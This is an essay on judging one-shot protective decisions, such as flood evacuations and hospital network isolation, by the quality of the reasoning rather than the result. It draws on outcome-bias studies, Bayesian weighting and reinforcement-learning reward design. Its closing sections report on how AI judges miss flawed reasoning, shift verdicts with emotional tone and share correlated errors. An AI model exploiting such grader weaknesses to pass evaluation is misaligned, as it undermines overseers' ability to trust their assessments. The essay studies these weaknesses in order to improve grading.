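# Grading One-Shot Protective Actions by the Quality of the Decision Instead of the Result

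## What is being graded, and why the result can mislead

A one-shot protective action aims to prevent harm, is taken once, is hard to reverse, and cannot be rerun under the same conditions. Examples include a county official ordering people out of a flood plain, a hospital's IT staff disconnecting its network during a cyberattack, and a ship's captain holding fire on an aircraft that the crew cannot identify. The choice must later be judged by an inquiry, a supervisor, a court or, if an AI system gave the advice, the engineers who train it. By then the grader knows the outcome, which the decider could not have known.

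A grader could be judging decision quality or outcome quality. Decision quality is how good the choice was given what the decider knew, or should have found out, when choosing, so an official who never called the levee engineer isn't excused for not knowing about a crack. Outcome quality is how good the events that followed the choice were, including the part due to chance. The two can easily differ. Training magazine's *The Art and Science of Making a Good Decision* describes a property investor who picks a building by throwing a dart at a map and makes a large profit, which is a bad decision with a good outcome. The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* gives the reverse case of a person who applies for a job they really want and doesn't get it. Applying was still right, and they should apply again if a similar job comes up.

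Poker players call it "resulting" when someone infers the quality of a decision from its result, as a colleague does when praising the dart-thrower's eye for property.

The *Handbook of Decision Analysis* defines a decision as an irrevocable allocation of resources, and in that sense a poker bet is as final as an evacuation order. But a poker player can try again within minutes and plays many thousands of hands over a career, while a county official may face only one serious flood.

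### The levee example

Suppose a town lies behind a levee, the river is rising, and the best available estimate puts the chance of failure tonight at 10%. The official can evacuate the town or let people stay. Measure all harm on one scale, so that money, injury and disruption add up in the same units. Evacuating costs 20 units whatever the river does. If the levee fails, the flood adds 50 units of harm when people have left and 500 when they have stayed. (The numbers are invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.)

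| Choice | Cost if the levee holds (90%) | Cost if the levee fails (10%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 20 | 20 + 50 = 70 | 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 25 |
| Stay | 0 | 500 | 0.1 × 500 = 50 |

The expected cost is the average over both possibilities, each weighted by its probability. Evacuating halves it, so on these odds and costs evacuation is the better decision. But the levee holds nine times in ten, so an official who correctly evacuates should expect to look foolish most of the time. When the levee holds, staying looks better by 20 units, because the town has paid for buses and shelters and lost trade, and there was no flood.

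The example also shows that a decision grade needs the sizes of the possible losses as well as their probabilities, so "choose whatever will probably turn out best" is the wrong rule. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for transportation leaders, warns against judging decisions by their outcomes, then describes the correct poker decision as the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51%. This works when the amounts at stake are about equal. On the levee, staying "wins" 90% of the time but has twice the expected loss, because the rare loss is so much bigger than the common gain.

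The decision and the result can each be good or bad, which gives four combinations. *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), an Amstat News column by the statistician Mark Otto, names each one. The levee example illustrates them as follows.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Good decision: evacuate | "Deserved win": the levee fails and the town is empty. Cost 70, where staying would have cost 500. | "Bad beat": the levee holds. Cost 20, where staying would have cost nothing. |
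| Bad decision: stay | "Dumb luck": the levee holds. Cost 0, where evacuating would have cost 20. | "Just deserts": the levee fails with people at home. Cost 500, where evacuating would have cost 70. |

In the top row, the deserved win involves 70 units of harm and the bad beat only 20, so a grader who looked only at total harm would swap the two. The labels "good" and "bad" compare each result with the harm the other choice would have led to on the same night. This comparison is possible for a levee because moving people out does not change the water, and everyone can see whether the wall broke. It mostly isn't possible for the hospital, because cutting off the network also changes what the intruder does next. Nobody learns how far the attack would have spread, so the grader may not know which column the case belongs in.

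Otto thinks dumb luck, a good result from a flawed process, is the most damaging combination because people are rewarded before anyone notices the flaw. The levee example supports his view, since an official who takes no protective action when the chance of failure is 10% will get lucky nine times out of ten.

People judge a decision by its result even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates short descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one pair of cases, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. The physician had the same information in both cases, and the students had that information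 too.

Baron and Hershey claim only that once the grader has all the information the decider had, the result of that one decision adds nothing to its grade. If the grader cannot find out what the decider knew, a bad result is still some evidence that the warning signs were there. Results over a run of similar decisions can also correct the estimated probabilities, though a single flood is a very small sample.

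### Where the distinction comes from

The complaint dates back to at least 1662, when the French philosopher Antoine Arnauld observed that people "fail to discriminate between fortune and wisdom", in a passage Baron and Hershey quote at the start of their paper. The distinction became a working principle in decision analysis, the field that Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, named in the 1960s. According to Stanford MS&E's *Engineering good decisions*, a memorial by his former students and colleagues, a participant in a seminar Howard was giving to General Electric asked whether his teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard later used the name "decision analysis" for connecting the theory to such problems. In an interview for Stanford Engineering's *Stanford Professor Ron Howard shares honors for pioneering ‘decision analysis’*, he said that nobody can rate the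 quality of a decision from the quality of the outcome that follows it.

In a 1968 article reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), Howard argued that a probability describes what a person knows, so it can apply to a single event. His example was a space program that depends on one launch of a hundred-million-dollar rocket. Similarly, a 10% chance can be meaningful for a levee that will face a particular flood only once. If probabilities are instead frequencies, that 10% means very little without many repetitions under unchanged conditions. Howard wrote every probability as conditional on a stated body of information. The term "information state", for the facts, warnings and options open to the decider at the moment of choice, expresses the same idea. Howard's view makes it possible to grade a single decision, but nobody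 can observe the 10% directly, so the grade is only as good as the estimate behind it.

The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that "a decision is therefore a bet", and that anyone judging it should look at the stakes and the odds. He called this a very familiar, elementary point, and it was familiar at least to decision analysts.

Annie Duke, who left doctoral work in psychology and became a professional poker player, brought the poker term "resulting" to a general audience. In a Nautilus interview, *The Resulting Fallacy Is Ruining Your Decisions* (2017), she says that a chess player who loses has almost certainly made a mistake and can look for it, whereas a poker player can play a hand perfectly and still lose. Her best-known example is the American football final of 2015. The Seattle Seahawks were a yard from the goal line with 26 seconds left when their coach called for a pass.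 An opponent intercepted it, and the next day's headlines called it the worst play in the game's history. In a 2019 talk reported by Wharton, Duke defended the call on the grounds that the chance of an interception was only 2%.

That number supports her argument but doesn't prove it. A low chance of disaster makes a choice good only if the alternatives were no better, and to know that we would also need the odds of scoring with a run and with a pass. This is why the levee example includes both rows of the table. In real cases we often have only one row, and calling a decision good because it was unlikely to go wrong can be as lazy as calling it bad because it went wrong.

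### Doctrine, and two ways to grade

Officials rarely work out expected costs from scratch while a river is rising. They follow doctrine, which here means the currently approved guidance for a class of situations. Suppose the county's flood manual requires an evacuation order whenever the estimated chance of failure reaches 5%. An official who follows the manual would order an evacuation at 10%.

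Outcome-based grading scores a decision by what happened afterwards. If the levee holds, the evacuation is recorded as a 20-unit loss, and a neighbouring town that stayed has no loss recorded. Process-based grading scores how someone made the decision, or whether they followed the approved steps, regardless of the result. A grader would check whether the official got the latest river reading, asked the engineer, compared the estimate with the threshold, and gave the order while the roads were still open. The official who evacuated passes, and the neighbouring town's official probably fails.

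This removes luck from the grade, an obvious improvement on resulting, but it works here because the manual happens to be right. If the manual is wrong, officials are graded on how well they follow its error. Suppose the threshold is 15% because the manual was written when far fewer families lived behind the levee. At a 10% chance of failure, an official who follows the manual lets everyone stay and passes every item on the checklist, but exposes the town to an expected cost of 50 instead of 25. An official who compares the expected costs and evacuates fails for knowingly departing from the manual. Nine times in ten the levee then holds, which makes the manual look right.

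So "process" covers two different standards, the soundness of the reasoning and obedience to the guidance, which agree only when the guidance is sound. In practice, there is strong pressure to use the second. The National Academies guide recommends good process partly because it helps a decision hold up under later scrutiny from legislators, journalists and employees, and it counts acceptability to political leaders and the public among the marks of a good decision. These are sensible concerns for an agency head, but they favor following the manual, which is usually the easiest choice to defend whether or not it was the best.

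Otto's column describes a real case in which it is hard to say which standard was met. American wildlife officials set duck-hunting rules with the help of a model designed partly to learn from each season's results. In a dry year, with few ponds and few ducks, the model unexpectedly prescribed a generous season, partly because a heavy harvest in a poor year would be informative. The technical team went along with it to keep regulators and hunters committed to the system, but learned afterwards that none of the regulatory teams had taken their full seasons. Otto asks whether this was a deserved win or dumb luck, and leaves the question open. I think he is right to, because the technical team followed its procedure while the regulatory teams quietly held back, and we can't tell from a tolerable result whose judgment was better.

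### How a grade becomes a reward

A grade on a person's decision affects a career or a court case, but a grade on an AI system's decision can change the system itself. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, a grader gives the attempt a number called the reward, and a training program adjusts the model to make attempts with higher rewards more likely. This adjustment doesn't require any explanation of why one attempt scored better than another.

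As a doctoral student, Howard invented policy iteration, a procedure that works out the long-run value of a rule for acting, improves the rule wherever another choice does better, and repeats. Stanford MS&E traces reinforcement learning directly to this work and to that of the mathematician Richard Bellman. Reinforcement learning often learns from outcomes, but this is compatible with Howard's refusal to rate decisions by their outcomes. Over enough attempts, luck averages out and the average outcome of a choice approaches its expected value, which is what Howard wanted people to look at.

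In the levee example, let the reward be the negative of the cost, and let a simulator play out both choices on each of many nights. One common training approach compares each attempt with the average of the attempts at the same problem. On a night when the levee holds, staying earns −0 and evacuating earns −20. The average is −10, so training pushes the model towards staying with a strength of 10. On a night when the levee fails, evacuating earns −70 and staying earns −500. The average is −285, so training pushes the model towards evacuating with a strength of 215. Over ten nights with one failure, the pushes towards staying total 90, which is less than the single push of 215 towards evacuating, so the model learns to evacuate even though the feedback was misleading on nine of the ten nights.

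The method fails without repetition. When an AI system advises a real county, the town either leaves or stays, with no second attempt to compare, and there is a 90% chance that the one result will favour the wrong choice. The next flood may be years away, on a different river with a different wall. A system that advises a hospital on whether to isolate its network has even less to learn from, since there may never be evidence of what the attack would have done. A simulator can supply thousands of floods, but someone has to enter the 10% probability. The model then learns to match that person's estimate, and more practice won't reveal whether the estimate is wrong.

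A trainer can grade the process by scoring the advice on the day against a written list of criteria, without waiting to see whether the river floods. The criteria would naturally come from the current manual. If the manual is right, the model gets a clear and immediate signal in place of a rare and noisy one. If the threshold should have been 5% and the manual sets it at 15%, each round of training makes the model more reliable at giving the wrong advice, and every county that uses the model gets the same wrong advice. Can process standards replace outcomes in grading decisions like these, or do they mainly teach people and machines to obey whatever the current guidance is?

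## Deciding how much weight a single result can bear

Whether process standards can replace outcomes depends partly on how much a grader loses by ignoring the outcome. We can calculate that loss with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose careful officials suffer a disaster in 2% of the dangerous events they handle, and careless officials in 4%. (These rates are invented, like the costs in the levee example.) An official has handled one event, and the grader, who knows nothing else about them, starts with even odds that they are careful or careless.

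The rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds of "careful" after the result = odds of "careful" before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of this result with a careful official, divided by the chance of it with a careless one.

| Result | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "careful" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 98% | 96% | 1.02 | 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.96) = 50.5% |
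| Disaster | 2% | 4% | 0.5 | 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.04) = 33% |

A quiet event raises the grader's estimate that an official is careful by half a percentage point. A disaster raises the estimate that the official is careless to 67%, and it takes about 34 quiet events in a row to cancel that out. But if the grader dismissed every official who had a disaster, a third of those dismissed would be careful. If nine officials in ten are careful to begin with, an official who has just had a disaster is still 82% likely to be careful.

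Disasters are rare, so the grader usually has only a quiet event to judge by. If half of all officials are careful, a quiet event raises the probability that a given official was careful by only about half a percentage point. Suppose the grader calls every official careful after a quiet event and careless after a disaster. The grader will correctly label 98% of the careful officials and 4% of the careless ones, an average of 51%, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

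The weight of a result depends on the ratio between the two rates, not the amount of harm. A flood that kills a thousand people is no better evidence of carelessness than one that kills ten, unless carelessness makes the larger flood relatively more likely. If careless officials had disasters in 40% of events instead of 4%, a single disaster would put the probability of carelessness at 95%. So one result can be strong evidence when a precaution almost guarantees safety and skipping it makes disaster likely, but few decisions about levees or intruders are like that.

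### How many cases it takes

Results do add up, but slowly. Suppose a researcher wants to show that the two groups really have different disaster rates. The usual standard is 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of cases needed from each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)²

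The first bracket contains the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. The second measures the chance variation in yes-or-no results in the two groups, and the last term is the square of the difference the researcher hopes to find. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 cases in each group. The researcher would expect about 23 disasters among the careful officials and 46 among the careless ones.

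An official who faced one serious event a year would need 1,140 years to build up that record, and one who faced an event every month would need 95. A national agency could pool cases from many counties, but it would then be evaluating a group or a procedure rather than the individual official.

Both calculations also assume that careful and careless officials face equally dangerous events. If a state sends its most careful officials to its most dangerous rivers, those officials may have the most disasters.

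### When a success and a waste look the same

Unlike in the earlier cases, the grader of a protective action often doesn't know what the result means, because they can't see the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the official had done something else.

Suppose a hospital's IT staff get an alert and disconnect the network, and nothing more happens. They either stopped an attack or cancelled a day of appointments over a false alarm. A quiet network is nearly certain in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is about 1, and the grader learns almost nothing about whether the alert was real. Disconnecting prevented the staff from getting better evidence. If they had stayed connected, a quiet week would have been good evidence of a false alarm, and a wave of encrypted files would have shown that the alert was real.

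A grader can sometimes find other evidence of whether the threat was real. For instance, investigators might find the intruder's software on a disconnected machine. But they have to look for it, and a supervisor who sees only a week without incident and the cost of lost appointments has little reason to send them.

Voters face this problem whenever a government spends money to prevent floods. Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied how voters judge presidents on disaster spending in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They combined results from the five American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 in over 3,000 counties with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. Their main analysis compared each county with itself over time, adjusting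 for national swings, recent damage and the county's previous vote.

Voters rewarded relief spending: an increase from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party there. The researchers estimated that one extra vote cost about $27,000. They found no reward for preparedness spending, whose estimated effect was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

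Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 over all future years, after discounting. The $15 is an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the researchers acknowledge that the next project might return less. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion a year on relief. Despite the returns on preparedness, a president who wanted votes had good reason to wait and spend on relief after a disaster.

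The missing counterfactual is one of five explanations that Healy and Malhotra offer for this pattern, and it probably doesn't fully explain it. Voters ignored even projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which counts against the explanation that they were unsure which president to credit. The researchers found more support for the idea that people reward money paid to them personally. Direct relief payments won votes, but collective relief, such as grants for clearing debris, did not. People can see that a road has been cleared, so a hidden benefit can't explain why voters gave no credit for that work.

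### Near-misses that pass for successes

An uneventful result can also hide a bad decision. Researchers call an event a "near-miss" when it had a real chance of ending in disaster but, by luck, didn't. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) restricts the term to good outcomes that depended on chance, so a last-minute rescue by a skilled crew doesn't count.

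Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's decisions ended in a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure, depending on the version each participant read. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as well as the successful one, but rated the manager whose mission failed significantly differently. A grader who does the same will rate the near-miss manager too highly and miss the chance to investigate a weakness that, by luck, came to light without a failed mission.

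Dillon and Tinsley's second set of studies tested whether near-misses change what people do next. Screenshots published with the paper show that in one experiment, both groups saw the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about near-misses. On another screen, participants entered each day's operations and could consult estimates of wheel damage. The people who knew about near-misses chose the riskier option more readily.

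Taking comfort from survival isn't always a mistake. In the example of the careful and careless officials, one quiet event is a reason to revise a probability by half a point. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were revising probabilities in this way, and concluded that this did not explain the effect. People felt safer after a near-miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. Giving officials better statistics may therefore not correct the effect, because they may accept the statistics and still take the risk.

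The effect extends to natural disasters and experts. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) studied floods and hurricanes. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that professional risk experts and the public behaved less protectively after a near-miss.

The effect of a near-miss depends on how people interpret it, though. In their later paper, Tinsley and colleagues found this complacency when people saw a near-miss as a disaster that didn't occur. According to the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman, when the description instead stresses how vulnerable everyone was, people take only about as many precautions as those who heard of no near-miss.

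Evidence from a real evacuation points the other way. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina. When Hurricane Fran followed, Dow and Cutter found no evidence of a "cry wolf" effect. A false alarm is different from a near-miss in a laboratory, and people who have left home for nothing may still think that leaving was sensible.

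A grader should record more than whether disaster struck. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History*, a study in NASA's technical archive, points out that pass-or-fail launch records can make a program with several near-misses look more reliable than a healthy one with a single unusual failure. A county could likewise get far more information than "no disaster" by recording how close the water came to the top of the levee, and a hospital by recording how many machines the intruder reached.

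### The case for keeping results in the grade

The best argument for counting a single result, even though it is weak evidence, comes from the economics of contracts. In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), Bengt Holmström considered an owner who pays a manager but can't observe how hard the manager works. He concluded that pay should depend on a signal besides profit whenever that signal carries information about the manager's action that profit alone does not. This is now known as the informativeness principle.

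The same reasoning works with the written record of a decision in place of profit, and the outcome as the further signal. It has four premises:

1. The grader wants to encourage care but can't observe it completely.
2. Care changes the chances of the various outcomes, even among cases with identical records.
3. Officials respond to the grade they expect, and they dislike having it depend on luck.
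4. The grader knows roughly how much care changes those chances, and can give the outcome as much or as little weight as it deserves.

If all four premises hold, the outcome carries useful information, and giving it a little weight lets a grader rely less on the other imperfect evidence and so encourage the same amount of care while exposing officials to less luck overall. If the second premise fails because the record already contains everything relevant about the official's care, the outcome adds only noise and the grader should ignore it. This agrees with Baron and Hershey's claim that a result adds nothing once the grader has all the information the decider had.

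Under Holmström's test, a rare disaster should count whenever the record is incomplete, but it should get very little weight. Suppose care takes an official 1 unit of effort and reduces the chance of disaster from 4% to 2%. If the grader encourages care only by penalising disasters, the penalty must be at least 50 units, since 0.02 × 50 = 1. Careful officials will then receive that penalty in 2% of events through bad luck. Suppose the grader instead penalises officials flagged by an audit of their working notes, which flags half of the careless officials and wrongly flags 1% of the careful ones. A penalty of just over 2 units is then enough to encourage care. A disaster still provides a little information that the audit missed, so it should get some weight, but the grade should depend mostly on the audit.

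Another side effect of the large penalty is that officials can avoid it by evacuating at the slightest rise in the river. When nobody knows what would have happened without an evacuation, it is hard to show that they evacuated too often.

A result that reveals a skipped check is much better evidence. Suppose a crew records in the log that it closed the floodgate, and water then comes in through the gate. Say this happens in 5% of events when the crew skipped the job and in 0.1% when they did it, because a closed gate occasionally fails. The likelihood ratio is 50 to 1, so a grader who started with even odds should now be 98% sure that the crew skipped it. A grader who was not allowed to consider outcomes would miss this evidence that the log is false.

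But the crew should then be graded on the skipped check, regardless of the damage. A crew that left the gate open on a night when the river stayed low made the same mistake, but no flood exposed it. If inspectors examine gates only after floods, they will catch the unlucky crews and miss the others, so they should also inspect some gates after quiet nights.

The fourth premise is the weakest for one-shot actions. To give a disaster its correct weight, the grader needs to know the 2% and 4% rates, and it would take over a thousand cases of each kind just to establish that they differ. Graders are also prone to the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey measured. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) reproduced it with 692 participants in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Holmström's principle shows that the ideal weight is above zero, but if the grader must choose between no weight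 and far too much, no weight may be better.

### Why repetition rescues a learning system

Luck averages out if a model practises enough, as in the levee simulation, and the 2% and 4% disaster rates give an idea of how much practice that takes. Suppose a model gets a reward of −1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, and a simulator runs each event twice, once with the model acting carefully and once carelessly. In 94% of these pairs, neither run ends in disaster, so the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about care. In about 4%, only the careless run ends in disaster, and training pushes the model towards care. In about 2%, only the careful run does, and training pushes the model away from care, so a third of the pairs that change the model make it worse.

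Over many pairs, correct pushes outnumber wrong ones by two to one. The average difference in reward approaches its true value of 0.02, and its typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. That error is about 0.24 after one pair. After a hundred pairs it is 0.024, which is still larger than the difference the model is supposed to learn. After ten thousand it is 0.0024, small enough to make the advantage of care clear.

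With a single real event, a trainer could compare the reward only with a predicted average, and predicting that average takes data from similar events, which the trainer doesn't have. The training program also doesn't reduce its update to account for the chance that the result was luck. If the model advised a town to stay and the levee held, a favourable reward makes that advice more likely next time. Training on the record of the same flood a thousand times doesn't help either, because each pass adds no new evidence and pushes the model further in the same direction, even if the result was luck.

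Even a long run of real events may not be enough if the model always takes the protective action. A system that disconnects the hospital at every alert will record many events where nothing goes wrong, but none of them will show what would have happened if the network had stayed up. The standard remedy in reinforcement learning is exploration, which means sometimes trying the other action. This does almost no harm in a simulator, but in a hospital it would mean leaving the network connected during a suspected attack.

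## Reconstructing what was known and hiding the result

To keep graders from giving the result too much weight, someone can reconstruct what the decider knew at the moment of choice and give that account, without the result, to graders who don't know what happened.

### Why telling graders to ignore the result isn't enough

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, each student rated the same medical decisions with a good ending and with a bad one, spread across a list of 15 cases. Across the seven matched pairs, the good ending raised the average rating by 0.70 points on a scale from −3 to 3. Students rated the success higher in 44% of the pairs, the failure higher in 9%, and both the same in the rest. Many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so the design probably understates the effect.

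The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight also said they had not taken outcomes into account, but all four had rated the successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points. Graders can therefore favor successes even when they agree that outcomes shouldn't count and believe they are ignoring them.

Aiyer and colleagues avoided the memory problem by showing each participant only one version of the heart operation. When a physician made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations. Only 44 participants said outcomes should not count. Their gap was 0.64 standard deviations, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. In every group, the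 average participant thought outcomes probably should count, so a county that recruits reviewers from the public can't assume they agree that outcomes should be ignored.

Neither experiment included a group that never learned the outcome, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from successes raising the rating and how much from failures lowering it.

Professionals judging care in their own specialty are also influenced by the result. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, keeping the care identical but changing a temporary injury to a permanent one or the reverse. They divided the versions among 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent reduced the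 share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change increased it by 28. Every patient was harmed, so these figures show only the effect of how severe the harm was.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments suggests why an instruction to ignore the result may fail. They asked 41 students to rate how much each argument for and against an operation mattered. When a physician had chosen surgery and it succeeded, students gave more importance to the arguments for operating. A grader who knows the result may therefore weigh the arguments honestly but still give them the wrong importance. This can't be the whole explanation, because when the patient had made the choice, outcome bias appeared without this shift in importance.

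Graders also shouldn't learn what would have happened if the decision-maker had chosen differently. In a third experiment, a man turned down an even chance of $200 and took a certain $100. Students rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30. Their average rating was 18.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost and 12.4 when they learned that it would have won, though he received $100 in both versions. If a hospital disconnects its network and investigators later find that the alert was false, the grader's file should also omit that finding.

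### Building a file without an ending

The reviewer first fixes the moment of choice and collects everything that had reached the decider by then, recording when each item reached them. If a gauge reading was taken at 8:50 but sat unread in an inbox until 9:40, the official did not know it at 9:00, although they might have been expected to look for it.

The moment of decision is harder to identify when nobody gave an order. An official who lets a town stay makes that choice repeatedly, and an inquiry tends to pick the last point at which an evacuation would have worked, which can be known only after the flood. A fairer rule is to treat the arrival of each new warning as a decision point and grade the official's choice at every one.

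Memory is a poor source for the file. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 study in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told people how a story had ended and asked what probability they would have given that ending without knowing it. They gave higher probabilities than people who didn't know the ending. An official interviewed after a flood may sincerely recall being more worried than they were. The best defence is to save the information automatically when the decision is made and to ask the decider that same hour for a short note of their reasons and the odds they gave. For instance, a hospital's software could store the alerts on screen when someone disconnects the network.

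The file must then list the options and warnings available at the time. Reviewers often work backwards from the disaster and collect only the warnings that pointed to it. A levee office may get forty reports of seepage in a wet spring, thirty-nine of which are not followed by a failure. A file that contains only the fortieth makes the failure look obvious, so it should include all forty. Options need the same care. After a bad result, reviewers say that the official should have considered other choices or gathered more information, but as Baron and Hershey point out, that argument is equally true when things go well.

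Whoever compiles the file usually knows the result, so hiding it from the graders may only move the bias to the compiler. A template with the same headings and the same period of pre-decision logs for every case helps. So does asking the decider, or someone who would defend them, to check the file for omissions.

A file can still reveal the result after its last page is deleted. A thick file suggests that lawyers were involved. Witness statements taken after a death may sound angry or ashamed. Even the existence of a review is a clue, since agencies rarely review uneventful nights. An agency can hide that clue by regularly sending graders files from such nights in the same format.

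It can also test whether the hiding worked by asking graders to guess the endings. Suppose half of 200 files ended in disaster. Graders guessing at random would get about 100 right. They can legitimately do somewhat better, because careless choices end badly more often. With the earlier disaster rates of 2% for careful officials and 4% for careless ones, and equal numbers of each, a grader who could tell them apart perfectly would still guess only about 117 endings correctly. If graders get 150 right, the files still contain clues to the result.

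When a case is too famous to disguise, an agency could copy Caplan and colleagues and give half the graders one ending and half another, telling them all beforehand that the ending may be false. The difference between the two sets of scores shows how large the outcome bias is, although averaging them doesn't remove it.

### Scoring independently, then revealing the result

Several graders should score the file without talking to each other, because experts who read the same case often disagree. In *Variation in Expert Opinion in Medical Malpractice Review* (1996), Posner, Caplan and Cheney had pairs drawn from 30 anaesthetists review 103 malpractice claims. The two reviewers agreed on whether the care was appropriate in 62% of the claims. They would have agreed on about 40% by chance, so they achieved 22 of the 60 percentage points available above chance. This ratio, 0.37, is called kappa,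 and it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

*Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (Hayward and Hofer, 2001) found even less agreement on whether better care could have prevented a death. When one physician reviewer thought a death was probably or definitely preventable, the next agreed 16% of the time and said it was definitely not preventable 18% of the time. These reviewers all knew the patient had died, so their disagreement was not about the result. Hiding the result removes one error that graders share, but they will still differ in what they expect of a competent physician.

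Averaging helps with that. If we treat 0.37 as the reliability of one reviewer, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k reviewers as

0.37k ÷ (1 + 0.37(k − 1))

Three reviewers reach 0.64 and five reach 0.75. The formula assumes that their errors are independent, so they should not confer first. If a senior officer speaks and four colleagues simply agree, the panel provides little more than one opinion. Averaging also can't correct a mistake that all the reviewers make, such as trusting the same bad manual.

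Graders should write down their scores and reasons before anyone reveals the result. They can judge the choice by the odds or by doctrine, but they need to know which standard to use before they open the file.

Some graders will want to change their scores once they learn the result. They should be allowed to if the result reveals a new fact about what the decider knew or did, such as water coming through a floodgate that the log records as closed, but not because of the size of the damage. Keeping the original score beside the revised one lets a supervisor see whether a new fact or the damage prompted the change. If nearly all the revisions after disasters lower the score and nearly all those after quiet nights raise it, the result is probably influencing the grades.

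### Whether AI judges have the same weakness

An AI model can grade many files quickly, and no colleague will mention the result to it in passing. Its training data may include a famous case, though, so removing the result from the file doesn't guarantee blind grading.

The nearest published evidence concerns a related weakness called "fallacy oversight", in which a judge looks at the final answer and misses faulty steps. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, included it in CALM, a set of tests for bias in language models that act as judges. They took pairs of correct answers to mathematics and science questions, one clearer than the other, and had a model rewrite the clearer answer so that its reasoning was nonsense but its conclusion was unchanged. A good judge should then switch to the other answer, and the six models tested did so in 91.7% to 98.5% of cases.

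Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated the test in October 2026. They shuffled the order of the answers and allowed for verdicts that change by chance when a judge sees the same question twice. Beyond chance, the number of flawed answers that five language models from 2026 overlooked ranged from 2 in every 100 (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 10 (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Of the older models, GPT-4o overlooked 1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 35. Eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation, overlooked between 1 and 12.

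So most current judges detect most broken reasoning, but the test is easy. In one rewritten answer, the price of a magazine depends on the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale. A bad argument for keeping a town in place would sound much more sensible, and these scores don't measure how often a judge would detect it.

Fallacy oversight also differs from outcome bias. Both answers in each pair reach the same correct result, so the result gives the judge no reason to prefer either. A correct answer to a mathematics problem is also fairly good evidence of sound reasoning, whereas a levee holding overnight is almost no evidence of a sound decision. Neither team gave a judge the same protective decision with two different endings, so neither study directly tests outcome bias in AI judges of such decisions. A researcher could easily run that test by giving a model the same file with the levee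 holding, with the levee failing, and with no ending. This would also supply the comparison that the human experiments lack.

In the October retest, the 2026 language models also changed 29 to 38 verdicts in 100, beyond those expected by chance, when answers were rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Nearly all the effect came from emotional rewrites of the better answer. Tone may not explain all of it, because the rewrites may also have made the answers less clear. Still, statements taken after a disaster are likely to be more emotional than those taken after a quiet night, so a compiler who leaves the tone in may let the result indirectly influence an AI judge.

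Adding more AI judges may not help as much as adding people. Lukassen and colleagues found that typed decision models and the 2026 language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups. The averaging formula assumes independent errors, so five AI judges that fail on the same files reduce error far less than five independent judges would.

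There may also be biases that nobody has listed yet. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used one model to search for new biases in another and built a harder set of test questions from the results. Four of five strong models did no better on it than random guessing. The researchers designed the questions to mislead, so the scores don't estimate everyday accuracy. One bias on their list is a preference for answers that exactly match a reference text, even when another answer is as good or better. This would be a serious problem if the reference text were a county's flood manual.

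### USS Stark and USS Vincennes

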